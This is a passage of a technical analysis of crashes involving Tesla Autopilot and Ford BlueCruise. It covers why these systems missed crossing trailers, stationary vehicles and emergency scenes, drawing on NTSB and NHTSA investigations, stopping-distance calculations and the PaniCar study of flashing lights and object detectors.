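The rear-end images cannot fully explain the crashes. According to the NTSB, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the radar detected it too. The car could therefore have braked for a trailer that its software did not recognise. The Williston data do not record the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Presumably, at least one sensor never registered it as an obstacle in the car's path, but the published data do not show which.

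Crossing traffic is difficult for radar in general because a trailer moving sideways directly ahead adds almost nothing to the closing speed. The gap closes at the car's own 74 mph, as it would with a road sign or a bridge. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Trouble With Semi Trucks & Another Shakeup Of The Autopilot Team* (2019) argued that computers struggle to tell a trailer from an overpass, and that Tesla had therefore programmed Autopilot to ignore crossing trucks. This is plausible because a car that braked for every bridge would be unusable. But the article is commentary, and the NTSB's findings on the two crashes do not mention overhead structures.

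Another outside explanation concerned the trailer's height. Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot ‘Blind Spot’*, relayed the journalist Jason Torchinsky's argument that a radar in the car's nose leaves a blind spot above the bonnet. He compared Williston with a crash in Utah, in which an unoccupied Model S moved forward slowly and hit the overhanging rear of a trailer.

A blind spot of this kind matters much more at parking distances than on a highway. If the radar is half a metre above the road and the trailer's lower edge is at one metre, the edge is 27 degrees above the radar's horizontal from one metre away, but only about half a degree above it from 50 metres away. The Utah comparison is therefore weak evidence about the Williston crash, where the car approached the trailer from far away.

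The evidence from the Delray Beach crash is more specific about which step failed, but it comes from Tesla. The company told the NTSB that the car's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat, and that no detection by the vision system ever matched the radar data. "Not consistently" suggests that the cameras detected the truck some of the time. Tesla also said that it had not designed the collision warning or the emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speeds. The NTSB's own, less specific finding was that neither Autopilot nor the collision avoidance systems identified the truck as a hazard.

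These statements point to two kinds of insufficiency. The braking system was not meant to handle crossing vehicles, which is an insufficiency of specification. Unsteady tracking of a large truck is a performance insufficiency, and the public evidence for it comes only from the Delray Beach crash. NHTSA's account of the rear-end images applies to the 2015 car, and the NTSB's brief on Delray Beach does not describe how Tesla trained the newer car's system.

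### How long was the trailer in the way?

Even a system that recognised trailers from the side would have had little time to stop the car if it started braking only after one entered its lane. For the Williston crash, NHTSA's investigator assumed that the truck accelerated at 1.08 m/s² and estimated that it travelled about 22 metres (72 feet) before the impact. The car hit the trailer about 14 metres behind the front of the tractor, so the tractor had travelled about 8 metres when it reached the car's path. Covering 22 metres from a standstill takes √(2 × 22/1.08) = 6.4 seconds, and covering 8 metres takes 3.9 seconds. The truck therefore blocked the car's path for about 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the car was about 83 metres away when the truck entered its path.

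Braking hard on a dry road, at 9 m/s², a car takes about 61 metres to stop from 74 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking within 0.7 seconds of the truck entering its path. At Delray Beach, a truck moving at 11 mph would have blocked the lane for about 2.6 seconds before the impact, leaving the car about 0.9 seconds to start braking.

These rough figures ignore the curve of the truck's turn and any brake delay. Slowing down without stopping might also have been enough, because the rear of each trailer would have cleared the lane a second or two later. To have more time, the car would have needed software that could predict from a truck's movement that it was about to cross.

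### Was it the bright sky?

In a blog post on 30 June 2016, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver in the Williston crash had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Teslarati quoted more of the post, which also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road. Xing and colleagues use this crash in their example of a triggering source.

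Direct glare is an unlikely cause. The sun was high and behind the car, and the witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. NHTSA's investigator added that the sun was lighting the objects ahead of the Tesla. Tesla's account could still be right because it was about contrast, and a sunlit white trailer could be about as bright as the sky behind it.

The slope of the road is a more serious problem for that account, because it affects how much sky was behind the trailer. The car was driving down a gradient of about 2.15 percent. The following estimates assume a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a trailer 4 metres tall, and level country beyond. At 125 metres from the trailer, the slope raises the camera another 2.7 metres, level with the trailer's roof. From farther away, the whole trailer appears below the horizon, against the ground. Sky fills more than half of the background to the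 trailer's side only in the last 55 metres or so, when the car is already too close to stop.

Trees on the skyline would leave even less sky behind the trailer. A pale road or haze might still have made the contrast poor, but no picture exists to show whether it did. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but none related to the crash.

Better evidence comes from track tests that NHTSA ran shortly after the crash on a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300, using a realistic artificial vehicle as the target. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively when the target crossed its path or turned left across it. The Model S therefore had trouble with crossing vehicles in general, not just with a white trailer under a bright sky.

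The Delray Beach crash is also evidence against a bright sky as a general explanation, because it happened before dawn, with little ambient light. The trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge and amber side lamps that worked when investigators inspected the trailer. The car, which had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, also failed to brake.

Darkness may have made that truck harder to detect, as a pale background may have done for the Williston trailer. Both crashes involved the side of a trailer crossing the car's lane, and this is the best-supported triggering condition for both. The bright sky Tesla cited remains a possible contributor at Williston only.

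### Roads with cross traffic

A car on a limited-access highway should never meet a truck crossing its lane, because vehicles join and leave by ramps. Tesla said in its owner's manual that Autosteer was intended only for "highways and limited-access roads" with an attentive driver. By the time of the Delray Beach report, the published conditions also specified areas with no cross traffic.

Neither road met that condition. Along the five miles around the Delray Beach crash site, the NTSB counted 34 intersecting roads and private driveways, and 17 gaps in the median where vehicles could cross. On average, a car passed a road or driveway every 240 metres, or about every eight seconds at 69 mph. Heavy trucks made up 6.4 percent of the corridor's 25,500 vehicles a day, or about 1,600 trucks. Trucks crossing the road were common, and guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles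 went in or out every day.

The software did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. At Williston, it classified US-27A as a "preferred" road because the road had a central divider, and it would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. A divider separates opposing traffic, but vehicles can still cross through gaps in the median.

Tesla was inconsistent in describing which roads were suitable for Autosteer. The company told NHTSA it had designed the system for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and both crash roads had a divider. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, noted in a statement attached to the Williston report that US-27A is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners read the manual. A driver could reasonably have believed he was using the system where Tesla intended.

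### Two agencies, two questions

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking, but its closing report noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists. The agency had asked whether the systems worked as designed and how they compared with the rest of the industry, and by that standard the Williston car had performed normally. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that their emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. A 2011 industry study had already left this type of collision unvalidated.

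The report also calculated that Teslas had almost 40 percent fewer airbag-deployment crashes per mile after Autosteer was installed. That figure includes miles driven with Autopilot on or off, so it is weak evidence about Autopilot's safety. It also doesn't measure whether the car could detect a crossing truck.

The NTSB investigated why the crash had happened and how to prevent another. It agreed with NHTSA that the system "was not designed to, and did not" identify the truck, and saw this as a reason to examine how and where people used the system.

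The agencies disagreed most clearly about inattentive drivers. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had considered distraction and other misuse during development, and that its safeguards appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk. Eight months later, the NTSB found that checking for hands on the steering wheel was an ineffective way to keep drivers engaged, because they can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

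The NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. In Williston, the one contributing factor it named was Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. In Delray Beach, it again cited a design that let the driver disengage, and added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

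It also listed NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers build in such limits. The NTSB had recommended this after Williston. NHTSA had replied that it had no current plans to do so but would use its authority if it identified a defect trend or found a system that had not performed as designed.

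## Why do driver-assistance systems hit stopped vehicles?

Driver-assistance systems have hit vehicles stopped in the lane ahead without braking, even though a stopped vehicle shows its rear, the view such systems were built to recognise. It should be easier to detect than the trucks at Williston and Delray Beach, which crossed from the side, a situation the Teslas' emergency braking was not designed for. One reason for the failures is that a stopped vehicle produces much the same radar signal as a sign or a bridge. Designers therefore make the car wait for the camera to confirm the obstacle before braking, and at highway speed the confirmation can come too late or never.

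### Why a radar echo is not enough

Stopped vehicles are hard for radar to distinguish from the scenery for the same reason crossing trailers are. The gap to them closes at the car's own speed, as does the gap to a sign or a bridge. When a car doing 70 mph approaches a vehicle doing 50 mph, the gap closes at only 20 mph, so radar can distinguish that vehicle from the scenery more easily.

A radar could distinguish a stopped vehicle from the scenery by position if it had fine enough angular resolution, the ability to separate two objects in almost the same direction. A typical US highway lane is 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide, which spans about 4.2 degrees at 50 metres but only 1.4 degrees at 150 metres. A radar that cannot resolve so small an angle cannot show whether an echo comes from the car's own lane or the shoulder. Height is no easier to resolve, since a sign 5 metres above the road is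 less than 2 degrees above the surface at 150 metres. Bends add to the difficulty because even on a gentle curve with a radius of 1,750 metres, the lane 150 metres ahead is 6.4 metres to one side of the car's heading, almost two lane widths.

Manufacturers may delay or refuse emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). At speeds above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles at all. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for vehicles, and about the effect of sudden needless braking on surrounding traffic.

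"Stationary" here covers only vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. A car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford does not count, because the system has already tracked it in motion. A driver can see the system handle queues every day and still be surprised by a car that had stopped before it came into range.

If nothing confirms the echo, cruise control treats the lane as clear. It holds the speed the driver set, or accelerates back to it.

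### The distances at 70 mph

The stopping-distance formula used earlier, *v*²/2*a*, gives 31.3²/6 = 163 metres for firm but ordinary braking at 3 m/s² from 70 mph (31.3 m/s), and 31.3²/16 = 61 metres for an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Neither figure includes the distance the car travels while the system recognises the obstacle.

The recorders in the Fords that the NTSB investigated log "no vehicle" when the combined radar and camera data show nothing within 150 metres. This is a reporting limit and not necessarily the sensors' range, but it is a reasonable benchmark for braking distances. At 70 mph, ordinary braking would have to begin before the car came within 150 metres of an obstacle. Emergency braking could wait until 61 metres, which leaves the system 89 metres, or 2.8 seconds, to determine whether to brake.

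At this speed, a system that waits for confirmation may still be able to avoid a collision, but it has to brake hard instead of gently, which is dangerous if the object turns out to be a bridge.

If a car has 150 metres to stop, ordinary braking is enough at speeds up to 67 mph, which is close to Ford's cut-off. This may be a coincidence, since Ford attributed the cut-off to false detections. But Ford also told the NTSB that wrong targets become more likely at long range, and a fast car has to detect stopped vehicles at long range to brake in time.

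### Culver City: a fire truck behind the lead vehicle

On 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The car had been following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph, so speed was not the problem. The fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing while its crew dealt with an earlier collision. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the crash from data that Tesla downloaded.

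Three to four seconds before the crash, the lead vehicle moved right to go around the truck. The Tesla no longer had a vehicle to follow, so its cruise control accelerated towards the set speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. Emergency braking never activated, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph. The driver reported no injuries, and the truck was empty.

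If the car accelerated steadily from 21 to 31 mph over the last three seconds, it covered about 35 metres. Stopping from 21 mph takes only 15 metres, even when braking at 3 m/s². The car therefore had room for an ordinary stop when the truck came into view, but it did not detect an obstacle until it was within about 7 metres of the truck.

The triggering condition was a stationary obstacle revealed when the lead vehicle left the lane, which engineers call a cut-out. The lead vehicle hides the obstacle until late, and its departure prompts the cruise control to speed up. In Culver City, this acceleration roughly doubled the energy of the impact compared with staying at 21 mph.

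Tesla's owner's manual described this situation, warning that cruise control might not brake, especially above 50 mph, for a stationary vehicle after the car in front had moved away. The crash shows that the weakness extended to much lower speeds.

The camera's data were not available, so it is unknown which sensor was late. As in the Williston car, both sensors had to agree before emergency braking, and Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire truck parked at an angle could well be such a shape. The brief does not describe how Tesla's software treated stationary radar echoes, so the filtering described above is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for this crash.

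Other manufacturers' systems also had this weakness. In 2018, Euro NCAP tested adaptive cruise control in ten car models. The tests included cut-outs and other approaches to stationary vehicles, and several models performed inadequately.

The driver saw the lead vehicle change lanes but not the fire truck. Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that its monitoring system "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive". The car had displayed four hands-on-wheel alerts in the last 14 minutes before the crash. But it detected no hands on the wheel during the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, and at speeds between 8 and 25 mph the software allowed ten minutes before the next alert. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, a design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

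### San Antonio and Philadelphia: two Fords at highway speed

Two crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that allows hands-free driving on approved highways. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

On 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the CR-V's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E, travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, hit a Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both of them died.

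The table compares the sight lines calculated by the NTSB with the stopping distances from the formula above.

| | Speed (mph) | Stop at 3 m/s² | Stop at 8 m/s² | Clear line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 74.7 | 186 m | 70 m | 396 m |
| Philadelphia, actual speed | 71 | 168 m | 63 m | 160 m |
| Philadelphia, at the speed limit | 45 | 67 m | 25 m | 160 m |

In the San Antonio crash, an approaching car could have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around the Honda, but she was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so her swerve did not suddenly reveal the Honda to it. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

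The Philadelphia car recorded better data. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the log shows no vehicle within 150 metres, although the distance to the Elantra fell from about 51 to 19 metres. The log first shows a stationary vehicle at 15 metres, 0.4 seconds before impact.

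The system gave that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera had registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it is unknown whether the car sounded it.

Braking at that point would have achieved little, because at 8 m/s² over 15 metres the car would still have hit the Elantra at about 63 mph. The last chance for a full emergency stop was around 2 seconds before impact, when the Elantra was 64 metres away and the system was tracking the Genesis. The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars until late, as the lead vehicle did in Culver City. The NTSB could not establish whether it did because the recorder held only two seconds of pre-crash data.

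Two separate layers failed to brake the Fords. The first was cruise control, which Ford had designed to ignore stationary vehicles at these speeds. This is an insufficiency of specification, since the car did what its designers intended. The cut-off is 65 mph in the NTSB's report and 62 mph in NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), but both cars were going well over 65. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, so a driver using it at the 70 mph limit in San Antonio would have been going too fast for cruise control to respond to stopped vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation.

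The second layer was automatic emergency braking, which according to the manual could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that, given the speed, the darkness and the stationary target, they would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to detect the vehicle with enough confidence to brake. This was a performance insufficiency, and it left the driver as the only dependable safeguard.

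Neither driver was watching the road properly. The San Antonio driver was looking at navigation directions and looked ahead for no more than about one second in the last five before the crash. Ford's monitoring camera still classified him as attentive, because a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its five-second timer. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. The camera recorded her as looking at the windshield, and investigators got the same result when they recreated her position. The phone in her line of sight was a second triggering condition, similar to the one in ISO's example of a car whose driver monitoring fails.

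The NTSB put driver inattention first in both probable causes, along with impairment in Philadelphia. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. For Philadelphia, it cited excessive speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit the car's speed. It concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. Ford's restriction on cruise control also would not have applied at that speed.

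NHTSA's defect investigation suggests that the problem is wider than two crashes. The agency opened it in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. The agency found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Ford models without the hands-free feature. Owners also reported having to brake hard because cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. The agency's provisional view, which is not a finding of a defect, is that limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors".

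NHTSA was still gathering evidence in June 2025, when it sent Ford *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). After the NTSB reached its conclusions in 2026, NHTSA said three investigations into BlueCruise were pending, the journalist David Shepardson reported. Ford promised to give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration".

### Key Largo and Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known court case about a stationary vehicle fits this mechanism less well. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving an Autopilot-equipped Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

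The SUV was not in a traffic lane, so a car that had stopped or turned at the junction would not have reached it. The first failure was that the car kept driving where its road ended. A filter for stationary radar echoes cannot explain that failure, but it might help explain why the car then did not brake for the SUV.

Tesla has said publicly that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. If so, the lack of braking is weak evidence about perception. Pressing the accelerator can also override emergency braking, and the recorder in the Philadelphia Ford had a field for such overrides.

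In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The award against Tesla was $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, Electrek reports. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in July.

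The verdict should not be read as a technical finding, because jurors divide responsibility on the evidence that two opposing sides present and can hold a company liable without deciding which sensor or processing step failed. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, concluded from the verdict that companies risk punitive damages when their marketing statements seem to overpromise. Independent reconstructions show when the system first registered the obstacle in the Culver City and Philadelphia crashes, but the damages and the 33 percent share don't provide that information for Key Largo.

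### Would other sensors remove the problem?

Lidar can locate objects precisely enough to place them in a lane, which is radar's weak point, but it also needs enough range. The lidar on Uber's 2018 test car reached just over 100 metres, a distance the car would cover in 3.2 seconds at 70 mph. That is enough for an emergency stop if the software triggers braking within about 1.2 seconds, but too short for ordinary braking. A newer radar with finer resolution would also help if it could separate objects about a degree apart, both horizontally and vertically.

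A camera-only system has no radar clutter to filter and does not need two sensors to agree. But it depends entirely on the camera, which registered no threat in Philadelphia. Without radar, that car would probably have lost its only detection, which already came late.

None of these changes would necessarily solve the cut-out problem. A better sensor may recognise the obstacle sooner once the lead vehicle has left the lane, but cruise control could still start to accelerate before it does.

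Test programmes have only recently begun testing at the relevant speeds. The Mach-E did well in the tests of its time, in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 50 mph. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety raised its test speed from 25 to 43 mph in April 2025. Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol tests cruise control approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. Its cut-out tests, however, go no faster than 56 mph and reveal a moving vehicle, according to the NTSB, so they do not reproduce the Culver City crash. These tests also rate the whole car, so a good result for a car with lidar would not show whether the lidar or the software was responsible.

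AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the two crashes.

From September 2029, a US standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate before impact, and the standard sets no minimum speed reduction. Even partial braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) away. In the crash data the NTSB cites, that drop in impact speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

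## Do flashing emergency lights degrade perception?

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at 16 scenes where US emergency crews or road workers had stopped on or beside a highway, starting with the fire truck in Culver City. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) has since shown that flashing emergency lights can lower image-recognition software's confidence that a parked car is present, mainly in the dark. But no investigator has found that the lights caused any of the 16 crashes, and driver-assistance systems also hit stopped vehicles that have no emergency lights.

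### Three explanations for the same crash

A fire truck at a crash scene is difficult for a driving system in several ways. It is stationary, so its radar echo resembles that of a sign or a bridge. The scene is unusual because crews often put out cones and flares and park at an angle to shield the people working. The truck's lights also flash into the camera. The table shows what evidence would distinguish between these explanations.

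| Explanation | What crash data would show | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is stationary | Similar crashes into ordinary stopped cars | Approach a parked vehicle with its lights off |
| The scene is unusual | Late detection of angled trucks or cones, in daylight too | Turn the vehicle or add cones, with the lights still off |
| The light disturbs the camera | Detection that comes and goes in time with the flashes | Switch the lights on and change nothing else |

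The explanations can also combine. In a car that brakes only when radar and camera agree, a light that disturbs only the camera can prevent braking even if the radar has detected the truck.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Teslas

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 13 August 2021, after identifying 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, injuring 17 people and killing one. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) says most happened after dark, without giving an exact share. The scenes included emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and cones.

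Later that month, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its software detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle, and how low light affected detection. The agency was therefore considering both the lights and the rest of the scene from the start.

In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. By then it had added six crashes, some of them into road-maintenance vehicles, and removed one, bringing the total to 16. In the removed crash, in Laguna Beach, California, in 2018, a Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. Excluding it was reasonable, but the crash is also a small piece of evidence that a Tesla could hit a parked vehicle without flashing lights disturbing its camera.

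NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives the main findings on the 16 crashes:

- Forward collision warnings sounded in the majority, immediately before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking acted in about half.
- Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, on average.
- Where video was available, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds.
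- All 16 happened on controlled-access highways.

A car travelling at 70 mph covers 250 metres in 8 seconds, far more than it needs to stop. In the 11 crashes for which the agency had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although all of the cars had detected hands on the wheel.

The warnings and the braking show that most of the cars detected an obstacle, but too late. Late detection fits all three explanations, and so does the high share of crashes after dark, since darkness makes an unlit part of a truck harder for a camera to recognise whether or not a lamp is flashing.

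In late September 2021, during the investigation, Tesla sent some cars a software update meant to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed. In October, NHTSA (2021) asked which incidents had prompted the update and whether it would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash. The agency's later summaries do not include an answer. The update used the lights as a cue, which is sensible because little else on a dark highway looks like them. It is therefore not evidence that the lights had disturbed the earlier software.

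NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three categories:

| Category | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
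| Car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| Car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

The emergency-scene crashes belong to the frontal category. NHTSA analysed 143 frontal crashes in detail and could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. The hazard was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8 (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

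NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, which Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to address. It also wrote that crashes were often severe when a disengaged driver encountered a situation beyond Autopilot's ability to detect obstacles or plan a path. It did not specify what put emergency scenes beyond that ability, and neither closing document lists flashing lights as a cause.

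If all 16 emergency-scene crashes are among the 143 frontal crashes, they make up about one in nine. Most of the frontal crashes would then have happened without an emergency scene, so flashing lights are not necessary for this kind of failure. They could still raise the risk, because a car passes far fewer emergency scenes than ordinary stopped vehicles. Measuring any increase would require knowing how often Teslas on Autopilot passed each kind of scene safely.

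Data that could show whether flashing lights impaired detection in individual crashes probably exist. In August 2022, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla when each car had warned and braked, how much the braking had slowed it, and which neural network it was running. It also asked which Teslas relied on cameras without radar. With the video from a crash, Tesla could check whether the software's detections had appeared and disappeared in time with the flashes. NHTSA's published account of its work describes hands-on evaluations of the cars' controls and driver interfaces, but no staged test with emergency lights on and off.

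### How a flashing light affects a camera

A camera pixel can record light only up to a maximum value. A bright lamp saturates the pixels around it, meaning they reach that maximum, and any detail there, such as the outline of a roof, disappears. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over other parts of the image as haze or streaks, called flare. Both effects are worse at night, when the lamp is much brighter than the vehicle carrying it.

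Automatic exposure can make this worse. The camera sets the exposure time and signal amplification for each frame based on the brightness of recent frames. When a lamp flashes, the camera may shorten the exposure, which darkens the rest of the vehicle in the image. When the lamp goes off, frames may be too dark until the camera readjusts. Repeated flashing can keep the exposure from settling.

A lamp's flash rate can also interact with the camera's frame rate. Suppose a lamp pulses 91 times a second and a camera films it at 30 frames per second with very short exposures. On video, the lamp appears to brighten and dim once a second, because 91 is one more than three times 30. If each exposure lasts as long as the gap between frames, the camera averages several pulses and the effect mostly disappears. Cameras use longer exposures at night, so the effect should matter less then.

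### The PaniCar experiments

Feldman and colleagues work at Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu. They first reported the effect in 2024 under the name EpileptiCar, using five dashcams sold with driver-assistance features. The 2025 preprint adds cameras from a Tesla Model 3 and a car by an unnamed manufacturer.

The team ran the recordings through four widely used object detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. These detectors mark each object in an image and give it a confidence score from 0 to 1. A driving system ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold.

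In the main test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with red and blue roof lights off and 15 seconds with them on. Detection confidence scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung widely with the lights on, at times falling below 0.4 in YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames from the Tesla camera, SSD scored a car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

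The size of the effect depended heavily on the lights. The team filmed 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue unit and seven from a red and blue one. With the blue unit, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 90 percent of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue unit, 20 percent of Faster R-CNN's scores were below 0.4.

For most of the follow-up tests, the team used a Samsung phone five metres from a car. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN with the lights on.

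| What the team varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding light | Daylight to darkness | Lowest score 0.95 in the brightest conditions, 0.59 in darkness |
| Exposure time | 1/500 to 1/30 second | Longer exposures gave wider swings |
| ISO (light sensitivity setting) | 300 to 3,200 | Higher settings gave smaller swings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 per second | No change |
| Colour of the lights | Blue, yellow, red | Wide swings with all three |
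| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Best average score at 10 metres |

A longer exposure and a higher ISO both brighten the picture, but one made the scores less stable and the other made them more stable. The paper does not explain why.

The evidence against a frame-rate interaction is clearer. The team found no change between 24 and 120 frames per second. They also pointed a light sensor at the blue unit and measured about 1.3 flashes per second. The detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate, so they were following the real flashes and not a pattern created by the camera. This doesn't rule out an interaction with lights that pulse much faster.

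Feldman and colleagues also tested three object trackers and found that the confidence scores still fluctuated. These fluctuations do not show that a driving system would lose track of an object, because it can keep a tracked object on its list through a short gap in detection.

### The proposed remedy

The team's remedy, software called Caracetamol, filters flare out of each frame and passes the result to a copy of the detector retrained on night-time images with artificial emergency lights added. The original detector still processes the unfiltered frame, and the software combines both sets of detections.

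On YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles, the filter and retraining together raised average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 for YOLO and from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. All of these figures measure confidence in detecting vehicles, so they do not show whether the retrained software would also brake unnecessarily more often.

Almost all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining, which raised its score to 0.80 without the filter. The best existing flare-removal method left it at 0.59, slightly lower than with no treatment. The images evidently still contained enough information to recognise the vehicles, so the problem was partly that the detector's original training had not prepared it for such scenes. YOLO needed both the filter and retraining to improve much.

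### How much of the Tesla crashes could this explain?

The experiments show that the effect exists in common detectors, but the team could not test whether it occurs in Tesla's software. On the EpileptiCar website, Feldman, Shams and colleagues say they do not know whether it caused the 16 crashes.

Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a repost of a WIRED article, quotes a similar disclaimer from Ben Nassi, one of the researchers. Nassi had suspected the lights from the beginning, though. He reasoned that police cars, ambulances and fire trucks differ in shape and size, so the type of vehicle could not be the cause. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the cause was the vehicles all being stationary.

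The same article includes a statement from NHTSA that some driver-assistance systems "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". The lights were present when these systems failed, as they were in the 16 crashes, but the statement does not confirm that they caused the failures.

The tests also stopped at 30 metres. An emergency stop from 70 mph takes about twice that distance, so at that speed the system has to recognise the truck from much farther away than the team tested. At longer distances the effect could be worse, because the vehicle is small in the picture and the glare can cover it, or weaker, because less of the lamp's light reaches the lens.

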